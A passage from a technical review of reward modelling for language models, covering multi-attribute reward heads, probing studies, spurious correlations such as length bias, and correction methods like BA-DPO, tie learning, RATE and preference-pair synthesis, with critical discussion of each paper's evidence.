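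ArmoRM did less well in later tests. Wang, He and colleagues compared it with its starting model using six scores from five newer benchmarks. ArmoRM was ahead on two scores and behind on four, and its average was lower, at 62.3 against 64.3. They also tuned the same policy against each model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the policy's score rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM and to 73.6 with the starting model. They apparently did only one run with each, so the difference is only suggestive, but it shows no advantage for 19 attributes and a gate over one overall score as a training signal.

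The diffusion model did better, with 74.8, without a gate or a verbosity correction. It generates all 19 scores and averages them with equal weight, so a higher verbosity score raises the reward. This average should be a poor reward if the 19 attributes are very different from each other, but the weights matter much less if the attributes mostly reflect one general impression of quality.

### Training both kinds of head together

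ArmoRM's heads can't affect each other during training, because the network that feeds them is frozen. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* instead proposes SMORM, a framework that puts a pairwise head and several attribute heads on one network and trains everything together. Its loss adds the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs to the squared error on ratings. The preference pairs and the ratings don't have to cover the same answers.

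The argument for joint training is that attribute ratings should push the network to represent differences in quality that a single preference label hides. That would make the pairwise head harder to exploit, since a policy couldn't get a high reward by doing well on one attribute and poorly on the rest. Preference pairs are easier to collect than good attribute ratings, so they should also help the network separate good answers from bad ones, even where ratings are scarce.

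To test this, the researchers trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork80K, a set of preference pairs, and on the HelpSteer2 samples that also appear in it. They then used the reward models on prompts from a different dataset, either to tune a policy or to pick the best of up to 405 answers, and a larger reward model scored the results. Training the two kinds of reward model separately and combining their scores worked well for tuning, but the weak attribute model made the combination worse than an ordinary pairwise model at picking answers. Joint training beat all alternatives in both tests.

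The pairwise head of the jointly trained model did about as well alone as when its score was averaged with the attribute scores. The attribute ratings therefore seem to have helped by changing the shared network. The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline that used the same attribute data. In the tuning and selection tests, though, the judge was a reward model trained on preference data from the same source as the test prompts, so its scores are an imperfect measure of quality.

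The paper offers a theorem to explain why the pairwise head is enough. For every answer, it states that

average attribute score ≥ c · (pairwise score) − ε

where c and ε are constants. The proof assumes a form of positive correlation. Take the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on each attribute head, and add up the gaps. The sum must not be negative. Gaps of +0.5 for helpfulness, +0.5 for correctness, +0.3 for coherence, −0.1 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity would pass, since they add up to +0.8. So the assumption allows individual attributes to conflict with the preference.

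It is reasonable for general preference data, where the preferred answer usually has better ratings. If the attribute heads mostly measured helpfulness, it could fail on data like Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where the preferred answer usually gave users less of what they asked for.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees very little. It also assumes that the network's internal vectors have bounded length, which bounds both scores, so the inequality holds for any c if ε is large enough. The result would be informative if ε had to be small, but the theorem only requires ε to be nonnegative. Raising the lower bound on the attribute score also doesn't necessarily raise the score. The experiments are better evidence for joint training than the proof is.

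### Ratings or pairwise labels?

A developer who can afford only one kind of data needs to know which is better. Wang, He and colleagues trained one version of their diffusion model on attribute ratings of 284,000 answers, half of the ArmoRM collection, and another on 273,000 preference pairs.

| Benchmark | Attribute ratings | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| PPE Preference | 61.3 | 63.0 |
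| PPE Correctness | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| RMB | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| RM-Bench | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| JudgeBench | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Average | 65.1 | 65.8 |

The paper concludes that pairs are better for predicting preferences and ratings are better for judging correctness. The first claim fits the table. The second rests partly on JudgeBench, where the ratings model trained on all 569,000 rated answers scored 58.6. But when the models were trained on similar numbers of samples, the pairwise model scored slightly higher there too.

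Even the doubled ratings data gave no clear lead. Over ten random seeds, the full ratings model averaged 65.9 and the pairwise model 65.8.

The comparison is also only loosely matched. A pair contains two answers, so the pairwise model was trained on about 546,000 answers, nearly twice as many as the smaller ratings model. But each rated answer came with several scores, which take more work to collect. The prompts, answers and label sources differed as well. A cleaner test would train both versions on the same answers, with data such as HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 project that added preferences to HelpSteer2's ratings. For now, neither kind of label appears to have a large advantage in benchmark accuracy. The stronger argument for attribute ratings is that developers can inspect them.

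### What overall labels already teach

ArmoRM's 19 heads are linear functions of a network that had learned only from pairwise preferences. If the heads predict attribute ratings well, the network must already have contained information about the attributes, and separate ratings may be needed only to find it.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested this with a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze various reward models and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read each of six attributes from the models' internal vectors. The harmlessness labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the other five from the first HelpSteer dataset. In the easier version, each attribute has two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". These are some of the accuracies:

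| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 79.1% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but that none does well on every attribute. The results for complexity and verbosity seem less encouraging, because models of very different sizes have nearly identical scores. Nine of the eleven reward models in the main results score between 90.7% and 91.1% on complexity, which is what would happen if the probes had learned to give every answer the most common label.

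Other results also suggest this. UltraRM-13B has the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B to within 0.1 points, though the table lists them in a different order, presumably by mistake. RM-Gemma-2B also scores 54.5% on harmlessness with two labels and 45.5% with three. These two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if its probe classified every answer as harmful in the first test and as harmless in the second.

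If so, RM-Gemma-2B's row shows roughly what a probe can score without using any information from the network, and no other model in the table beats it by more than 0.2 points on any attribute except harmlessness. But Huo and colleagues say they balanced the labels, so the test set would have to be more lopsided than they intended. The three-label version shows some signal. On correctness, for example, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 51.5% and the LLaMA-3.1 baseline scored 46.5%.

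The harmlessness result is much stronger, at 90.9% compared with 54.5%. But the baseline reached 80.4%, so much of this information may come from earlier training. The paper is inconsistent about whether its baselines were also trained on preference data, which makes it hard to tell what preference labels added.

Huo and colleagues also found that MRMBench scores predict how well a policy performs after tuning, with correlations above 0.8 for each attribute. The ten reward models in this test differed in size and in the number of preference pairs they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000. More data could easily raise a reward model's scores on every attribute and also improve the policy tuned with it, so the correlations don't show that each score specifically predicts performance on its own attribute.

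*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* looked for attributes without using attribute labels. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's internal vector from the chosen answer's. They then found the directions along which these differences varied most and used each direction as a head.

Some heads fitted particular attributes well. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, an ordinary head trained on the same pairs got 69.0% of comparisons about humour right, and the best of the new heads got 96.4%. For user-friendliness, the scores were 50.6% and 79.8%. The researchers picked the best of 100 heads on the test data itself, which inflates the new heads' scores, but luck alone can't explain them. Each category had a little over 80 comparisons, and the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would score only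 about 65% on a set of that size, even if each head's choices could be reversed.

A second test avoided choosing heads this way. The researchers gave the system five labelled examples of an attribute and let it weight the 100 heads to fit them. Average accuracy over five attributes was as follows:

| Heads | 2B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads (uniform) | 84.8% | 82.3% |
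| 100 random heads (Gaussian) | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 heads from the preference data | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Random heads beat the trained head in three of four cases. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the five examples, which identify the attribute to score, and that the relevant information is spread across the network's internal vector. Using directions from the preference data added more than 5 further points in both models. Reward models trained on overall labels therefore seem to encode separate attributes but mix them in their single output, and a few labels about one attribute can recover much of the information lost in that mixing.

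Some of these attributes also overlap heavily. The weights for storytelling had a correlation of about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, so scoring all three may take little more than one head.

### What people mean by an attribute

Attribute heads are useful for personalising a model only if the attribute in the data is the one people mean when they ask for it. Chen and colleagues examined this with PRISM, a dataset in which people said how important seven attributes were to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. They looked at whether, for example, people who put factuality first give more credit to factual answers.

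The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the attribute. They tried three measures:

- **A text proxy**, such as the density of numbers and names as a sign of factuality.
- **A combination of 12 text features**, weighted to match how people had perceived answers.
- **A profile of the model that wrote the answer**, based on how other people had rated that model's answers on the attribute.

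For each measure, they estimated how much more weight people gave an attribute when it ranked higher among their own priorities. The coefficients averaged 0.00 for the text proxies, 0.33 for the combinations and 0.85 for the profiles. People who cared most about an attribute therefore preferred models that others considered strong on it, but gave no detectable extra weight to the text features meant to represent it.

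Answers that the text measures scored as more relevant to the prompt or more coherent clearly got higher ratings. The zero means that this effect was no stronger, on average, among people who said they valued the attribute.

One reason is that most proxies were only weakly related to what people perceived. The density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to perceived factuality, while longer answers seemed more factual. A head trained on people's ratings of factuality could therefore partly learn to score length, even if every rater answered honestly.

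Across the 21 models, the average correlation between the seven attributes was 0.92, so a model that people considered factual was usually one they also considered fluent, creative and safe. If all seven attributes correlate at 0.92, the formula above gives an effective number of about 1.15, and one component accounts for 93% of the variance. Ratings of single answers are probably less correlated, because averaging over many raters smooths out individual disagreements.

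After Chen and colleagues removed the common factor of perceived quality, people's priorities still predicted which attributes they rewarded, with an average coefficient of 0.29. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average coefficient was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when they tested profiles alone. An attribute can therefore carry the information a particular user needs even if it adds very little variance to a set of ratings.

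Recovering that information from a single answer is harder, because the profiles describe whole models, averaged over many answers and raters. The combinations of text features, which work much like simple attribute heads, correlated at only 0.01 to 0.12 with how new people perceived individual answers. A reward model has far richer features than these 12, but it must also separate a small attribute-specific signal from a strong general impression.

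## When two attributes rise together in the data

Ratings of different attributes tend to rise together, so in many training pairs the preferred answer is, for example, both more truthful and longer. A reward model that learns to reward length instead of truthfulness may seem accurate until the policy starts to write answers that are longer but less truthful.

### Three sets of weights that fit the same labels

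Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of truthfulness and length. Write d₁ for how much more truthful answer A is than answer B, and d₂ for how much longer it is. The score gap between them is

w₁ · d₁ + w₂ · d₂

If the two differences are equal in every training pair, the gap is (w₁ + w₂) · d₁, so the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then fit the labels equally well. They disagree on a new pair in which A is more truthful by 1 but shorter by 1:

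| Weights (truthfulness, length) | Score gap on the new pair | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |

Ten times as many labels wouldn't help, because the new pairs would have the same property.

Training still ends with particular weights, which depend on how the network represents the two attributes. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, gradient descent credits each attribute in proportion to the square of its scale in the representation. If length has three times the scale of truthfulness, it gets 90% of the credit, and the model gives a longer but less truthful answer a 0.83 chance of winning. Real reward models aren't linear, but the example suggests why an attribute that is easy to detect in a text, such as length, can displace one that is hard to check.

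If the correlation is below 1, some pairs contain information about how to split the credit. When the differences d₁ and d₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of d₁ − d₂ is 2(1 − ρ). A developer therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − ρ) times as many pairs to estimate the split as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes, which is 2.5 times as many at a correlation of 0.6 and ten times as many at 0.9.

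### Truthfulness and instruction following at four correlations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters in practice, using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They computed the preference labels from a formula instead of asking people, so they knew the right weights:

reward = 0.25 · truthfulness + 0.75 · instruction following

They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the two score differences. The reward model was a small three-layer network on top of frozen text representations from Llama 3 8B. It received the texts and the labels but not the scores.

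Each model was tested on two sets of unseen pairs. One set had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only conflicting pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better. The second column below gives the expected share of conflicting pairs in the training data, calculated with the same arcsine formula as for helpfulness and harmlessness.

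| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Across the table, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on pairs with the same correlation as the training data, but by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. A developer who tests on held-out training data, as most do, would hardly notice a problem.

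The gap between the two accuracy columns overstates the effect of correlation, because the gap is already 4.8 points when the correlation is zero. When the two attributes disagree, their contributions partly cancel, so the difference in reward is smaller and the choice is harder. The drop in accuracy within the last column is the better measure of correlation's effect.

The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is closest to ordinary practice. The size of the loss may be different for a larger reward model. The model tested here got only 69% of pairs right even when the attributes were uncorrelated and the labels followed a fixed rule, so its frozen representations probably captured both attributes poorly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also stress that this problem is statistical, and that unlimited data would solve it at any correlation below 1.

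### What happens at perfect correlation

When two attributes have a correlation of exactly 1 in the training data, a reward model has an expected error of 50% on pairs where they conflict, unless its pretrained network happens to favour the right attribute. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the type of prompt always matches the labeller's objective.

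They used a version with synthetic labels that other researchers had added, so every pair had a label for both objectives. They could then vary how often the prompt matched the objective in 30,000 training examples. The reward model also received the objective as an input. The table gives its accuracy on mismatched examples, such as helpfulness judgements on provocative prompts.

| Matched examples in training | One network | Separate heads | Separate heads and an adversary |
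|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary is an extra network trained to predict the objective from the reward model's internal representation. The reward model is trained to make that prediction fail, which discourages it from relying on the kind of prompt. This helped when at least a tenth of the examples were mismatched. With no mismatched examples, all three designs scored within a few points of chance, and the most elaborate one did worst. A better architecture seems to help the reward model learn more from a few informative examples, but the model still needs those examples.

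A model may need only a few labels to choose between weightings it has already learned. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) simulated two kinds of user who wanted opposite options in half of all pairs. A single reward function can do no better than chance on that half, so its accuracy was about 75%. They then trained a model on many users of both kinds and conditioned it on a new user's choices. Its accuracy was 80.0% after one choice, 88.2% after three and 97.2% after ten. The options were numbers between 0 and 1, so real texts would be harder.

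### Longer answers in MultiPref

Developers don't always know which attributes to separate, because labels can also reward attributes that nobody asked about. Length is the best-known example. By 2024, some researchers had proposed correcting for it by penalising or normalising length in the DPO objective. Others had proposed giving the reward model a separate head for length and discarding that head before tuning the policy.

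Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (*BA-DPO*, 2026) studied length and formatting in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of 227 annotators. After dropping ties, they had 30,847 judgements. They called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the comparison, and formatted if it contained Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists.

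| Attribute | Judgements where only one answer has it | Odds that this answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 58.7% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Formatting | 26.4% | 2.7 to 1 |

Ordinary DPO on these labels lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 96 tokens, or a third, and those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by 68 tokens. The share of answers with Markdown barely changed. In the smaller model it rose from 58.3% to 61.8%, which is within the variation between training runs.

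Two attributes with the same odds in the labels had very different effects on the policy. One possible reason is that fewer than half as many judgements involved a difference in formatting as in the other attribute. A developer can't predict how far an attribute will shift just by counting how often it wins.

### A bias term in the DPO loss

Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds one learned number to the DPO loss:

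loss = −log σ(u + θ · Δ)

Here u is the usual DPO score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Δ is +1 if only the chosen answer is long, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise. The number θ represents the labellers' bias towards long answers. Training adjusts θ and the policy together, but the finished policy doesn't use θ.

Take 100 judgements in which only one answer is long. The long answer wins 73 of them. At the start of training u is 0, so under ordinary DPO every judgement pushes the policy with a strength of 0.5. The net push towards long answers is 73 · 0.5 − 27 · 0.5 = 23.

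Now set θ to 0.99, the logarithm of the odds. Each win for the long answer then pushes with a strength of only 0.27, because the bias already explains most of it, while each win for the short answer pushes with a strength of 0.73. The totals, 73 · 0.27 and 27 · 0.73, cancel. Pairs of similar length push as hard as before.

With θ at 0.99, the whole advantage of long answers would count as bias. The learned values were lower, about 0.8 for the small model and 0.7 for the large one, so some of the advantage remained in the policy's reward.

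Ferrara and colleagues also measured a "held-out gap" in how accurately each policy's implicit reward predicted new judgements. The gap is its accuracy on pairs where only one answer was long, minus its accuracy on pairs with answers of similar length. A large positive gap suggests that the policy has learned to use length. R-DPO and SamPO in the table are two of the 2024 corrections for length.

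| Policy | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, shared and individual biases | 335 | 0.001 | 347 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. Some of the remaining length may be useful content, but some is probably there because of how BA-DPO defines "long". Its bias term has no effect on pairs whose lengths differ by a factor of less than 1.5. Ferrara and colleagues also report the odds with a threshold of 1.25, and the two sets of figures imply that the longer answer won about 65% of the judgements on pairs between those thresholds. BA-DPO attributes all of those wins to quality.

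They interpret R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that it reversed the bias instead of removing it. This is plausible, but a gap of zero isn't clearly the right target. Pairs of answers that differ a lot in length may also differ more in quality, which would make them easier to predict even for a policy that ignores length. Biased votes would make those pairs harder for such a policy to predict.

It is also uncertain whether the shorter answers were as good. At 8 billion parameters, the reward model used as judge gave BA-DPO 6.1 and DPO 6.5, but it ranked all the methods in order of length, so the gap may reflect length rather than quality.

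### Why votes can't reveal a shared bias

The three sets of weights at the start of this section have a counterpart in BA-DPO. If every labeller's bias towards long answers rises by some amount and the reward for long answers falls by the same amount, the model predicts exactly the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how much more one labeller favours an attribute than another, but not how much all of them favour it beyond its real value.

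In practice, the starting point breaks the tie. Training begins with θ at 0 and the policy equal to the starting model, and in the BA-DPO experiments θ absorbed most of the shared preference before the policy did. By default, BA-DPO therefore tends to keep the attribute as common as it was in the starting model. Developers can choose a target rate instead. Half may be a fair rate for women's names in signatures, but there is no equivalent rate for length.

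The researchers tested the method on data where they knew the true bias. They added a signature to each answer in UltraFeedback and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. The small model started by signing with a woman's name 49.8% of the time. After DPO it did so 96.4% of the time, although the preference would win only roughly 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. After BA-DPO it did so about 55% of the time.

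Simpler methods for handling disagreement between annotators did poorly here. One of them, Group-DRO, gives more weight to groups that the current policy serves badly. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because a bias that every group shares doesn't show up as disagreement.

BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that a developer names, and correcting one can make another worse. When Ferrara and colleagues ran R-DPO at its published strength, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%. With length penalised, the training pressure seems to have shifted to formatting. Naming formatting in BA-DPO cut the held-out formatting gap from 0.066 to almost zero in the small model, but only to about half its DPO level in the large one.

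### What ties teach

Another way to separate two attributes is to add pairs in which only one of them varies. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in an attribute that shouldn't matter. Each answer in a tie has an equal chance of being marked the winner in the training data.

If m is the score gap between the two answers, the average loss on a tie is

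−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

and it is lowest when m is zero. Suppose truthfulness should count and length shouldn't. A tie then consists of two equally truthful answers, one of them longer by 1. The three sets of weights that fitted the original labels equally well now have different losses:

| Weights (truthfulness, length) | Score gap on the tie | Average loss | Strength of the push towards zero |
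|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 |

The last column also shows why some ties are more useful than others. The model learns nothing from a tie between two responses it already scores equally. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary preferences first, then use it to choose ties from a larger pool. They propose two selection rules.

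The more exact rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the irrelevant attributes. It needs the gradient of the loss on every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. The simpler rule picks the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction and needs only the model's ordinary outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that the simpler rule is the best available without more information, but only for small changes to a simplified model and under a particular assumption about how the ties vary.

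They tried both rules on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with two tasks:

- **Hotels.** The model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined most of a hotel's quality. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, went along with quality in training but against it in the test. To make a tie, the researchers took the winning hotel's profile and replaced those seven fields.
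- **Emojis.** The safe answer in a pair from PKU-SafeRLHF always won. It usually had more emojis than the unsafe answer in training and fewer in the test. To make a tie, the researchers removed the emojis from a copy of the safe answer.

With 500 ties, the lower-compute rule reached 92.1% accuracy on the hotel test and 68.4% on the emoji test, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for ties chosen at random. On the hotel test, it did better with 300 ties than random selection did with 750. It was about as good as the higher-compute rule on hotels and better on emojis, so the extra computation doesn't seem worthwhile here. The advantage of either rule shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool.

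A developer can delete emojis from an answer, or change a field in a hotel profile, without altering the rest. Cutting an answer to half its length without losing anything useful is much harder. If a developer cut a good explanation in half and labeled the two versions a tie, training would teach the model that the missing half was worthless. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how to make reliable ties from natural preference data.

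### Measuring an attribute by rewriting twice

Before correcting a reward model for length, a developer should find out whether length affects its scores. The naive comparison, which subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long ones, is unreliable when length is correlated with another attribute the model rewards. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to complete answers and 0 to incomplete ones, regardless of length. If 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are complete, the averages differ by 0.4, even though length has no effect on the model's scores.

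A better test would compare two versions of one answer that differ only in the target attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write such versions without changing anything else, but it changed other things too.

In one experiment they took film reviews and measured how a reward model responded to reviews that start with a vowel, which should make no difference. They had added typos to the reviews that did start with one. When GPT-4o changed the opening of a review to a consonant, it also corrected the typos:

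| Version | Starts with | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Consonant | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | No | −5.6 |

When the original is compared with the first rewrite, the opening vowel appears to have an effect of −2.0, but all of it is due to the typos. RATE instead compares the first rewrite with the second. GPT-4o has removed the typos from both, so the measured effect is zero. RATE averages this difference over many answers. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

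Across the full set of reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates drifted further from zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, and that effect should be close to zero too. As they increased the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the reviews, the naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and RATE's estimate didn't drift.

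Reber and colleagues then tested several reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. The naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models, NCSOFT, was developed to remove length and other biases from an earlier model. By RATE's measure, its length bias had fallen less than the naive comparison suggested, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

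The RATE results suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from the naive comparison. The result for length deserves some caution, because RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. That is reasonable for typos. But when GPT-4o shortens an answer it has to drop something, and when it lengthens the short version again it can't recover the lost details and may add generic sentences instead. RATE would then measure only how padding affects the reward, not whether the reward model favours the longer answers that models ordinarily write.

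The 96 extra tokens in MultiPref are also compatible with a small effect of length itself. Even a perfect reward for one attribute changes other attributes that correlate with it, so if longer answers tend to be more complete, rewarding completeness alone will make a policy's answers longer.

### When length is part of quality

Extra length is part of an answer's quality when it adds a missing step or a necessary warning, but it is a bias when the same information in fewer words would have served the user equally well. Preference data rarely include the comparisons needed to distinguish these two cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are scarce.

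The right length also depends on the task. In an example from the same paper, reward depends on the squared distance from an ideal level of conciseness, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. An extra hundred words might improve a story but make a summary worse. BA-DPO uses the same bias for every prompt, so on mixed tasks it could under-correct the summaries and over-correct the stories. A single average effect from RATE would hide the same difference. Differences between tasks may partly explain why wordier answers win in some public datasets and lose in others.

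For attributes such as names in a signature, a developer can reasonably declare the whole effect a bias. For length, it is better to collect data that shows how much of the effect is bias. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased to fix the shared level that ordinary votes can't determine, but it isn't clear how to find such people when nobody agrees on the right length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose asking labellers for a short reason with each choice, and generating pairs that differ in a single attribute. For length, that would mean writing the same points at two lengths and asking people which version they prefer.

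## Building pairs around one stated criterion

Pairs that differ in only one attribute are rare in ordinary data, but a language model can write them on request. The developer names a criterion, such as "be more supportive" or "cite primary sources", and the model produces texts that meet it to different degrees. Labellers in the 2019 GPT-2 experiments also judged one stated attribute, but they chose from whatever continuations the policy had written. Controlling how the texts differ should make each label more informative, provided the other attributes stay the same.

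### One comment at five levels

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for 19 attributes. Nine describe style, such as humour and formality, and ten are values from a psychological theory, such as security and tradition. For each attribute, they took 100 comments from each of 680 Reddit communities and had Llama 3 405B rewrite every comment at five levels of the attribute. The five versions of each comment form ten pairs, which gives 680,000 pairs per attribute.

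Nobody had to label the pairs, because the version written to show a higher level of the attribute counts as the winner. A 1-billion-parameter model then learned to detect the attribute by training on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The 19 detectors correctly ranked between 98.4% and 99.8% of held-out comment pairs. But Llama 3 405B had written those pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so a detector that had learned only patterns in that model's writing would also score well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the attributes directly with human annotations.

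Llama rewrites both texts in a pair, so any quirk it adds at every level cancels out. Reber and colleagues rewrite twice for the same reason. When they reversed the sentiment of answers from HH-RLHF and then reversed it back, ArmoRM's scores didn't return to their original values.

Changes that depend on the level don't cancel. In the paper's example for supportiveness, the five versions, from least to most supportive, have 57, 36, 18, 24 and 49 words. Length doesn't rise steadily with supportiveness, so it would be a poor cue for it here. But the most supportive version is also the most excited, with "omg" and two exclamation marks, while the middle one is flat and impersonal. A detector trained on such texts could learn enthusiasm as well as support.

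*RewardExplainer* (2026) checks rewrites by having two language models score each one from 1 to 10 on whether it changes the target attribute and preserves everything else.

Li and colleagues used their detectors to predict which of two Reddit comments got more net votes. Average accuracy over 45 communities was 83.7% without the attributes and 84.9% with all 19. It was 84.5% with only the style attributes and 84.4% with only the values, so the two groups seem to carry much of the same information.

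A small human check is less convincing than the paper suggests. In a history forum where the model gave "stimulation" a high weight and "security" a low one, human ratings of these attributes correlated with the votes at 0.10 and −0.04, respectively. Each correlation comes from 100 pairs of comments, so the margin of error is larger than the difference between them.

### Revising the losing answer

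In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) build preference pairs with a method they call CLAIR. A stronger model revises an answer from the model they want to tune, changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the preferred answer in the pair.

In CLAIR, the reviser is told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so the pairs don't isolate one attribute. In one example, Llama 3 8B miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number from two to three but also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so training on the pair rewards both changes.

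D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of tokens that appear in both by the number that appear in either. CLAIR's pairs of original and revised answers averaged 43%. Two answers with 100 distinct tokens each would reach that figure by sharing about 60. Pairs of independent answers from Llama 3 8B averaged 39%, so the revisions were only slightly closer to the originals than a second attempt would have been.

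D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got the 43% figure by comparing the winning and losing texts, and it was the highest among the four datasets they tested. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites it instead as the overlap between the differences that CLAIR intended and those it produced, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't measure.

They tuned Llama 3 8B on 32,000 pairs from each dataset and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the best gain among 18 checkpoints, in percentage points. Their own objective, APO-zero, raises the probability of winning responses and lowers that of losing ones. DPO's objective requires only a wider gap between the two probabilities, so both can fall.

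| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the losing answer (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges two answers from Llama 3 8B | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes its own winning answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answer both in CLAIR and in the pairs in the last row, so the 9-point difference between them with APO-zero supports keeping the two answers in a pair similar. But with DPO, judged pairs did better than CLAIR. On a later version of the benchmark, DPO gained about 5 points with either dataset. Small contrasts seem to help, but how much depends on the training objective.

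Tuning on CLAIR pairs also lengthened answers on a separate benchmark of open-ended prompts, by an average of 520 characters with APO-zero and 966 with DPO.

### From a criterion to a pair

Wang, Lu and colleagues don't edit an answer to meet a criterion. Their method, CAPS, collects many answers and searches for pairs in which the criterion appears to explain the difference:

1. **Write prompts.** DeepSeek-V3.2 reads a criterion and writes prompts for which it should matter, ten for each general or legal criterion and two for each medical one.
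2. **Collect answers.** Several models answer each prompt at different levels of randomness, for a total of 20 answers.
3. **Score each answer twice.** A criterion judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the answer meets the criterion. A blind judge, which doesn't see the criterion, scores overall quality on the same scale. Each judge scores three times, and the median counts.
4. **Test the prompt.** An activation test checks whether answers that meet the criterion also get better blind scores.
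5. **Select pairs.** An attribution ratio compares the gap in criterion scores with the gap in blind scores.
6. **Tune the policy.** Ordinary DPO uses the selected pairs, without the criterion.

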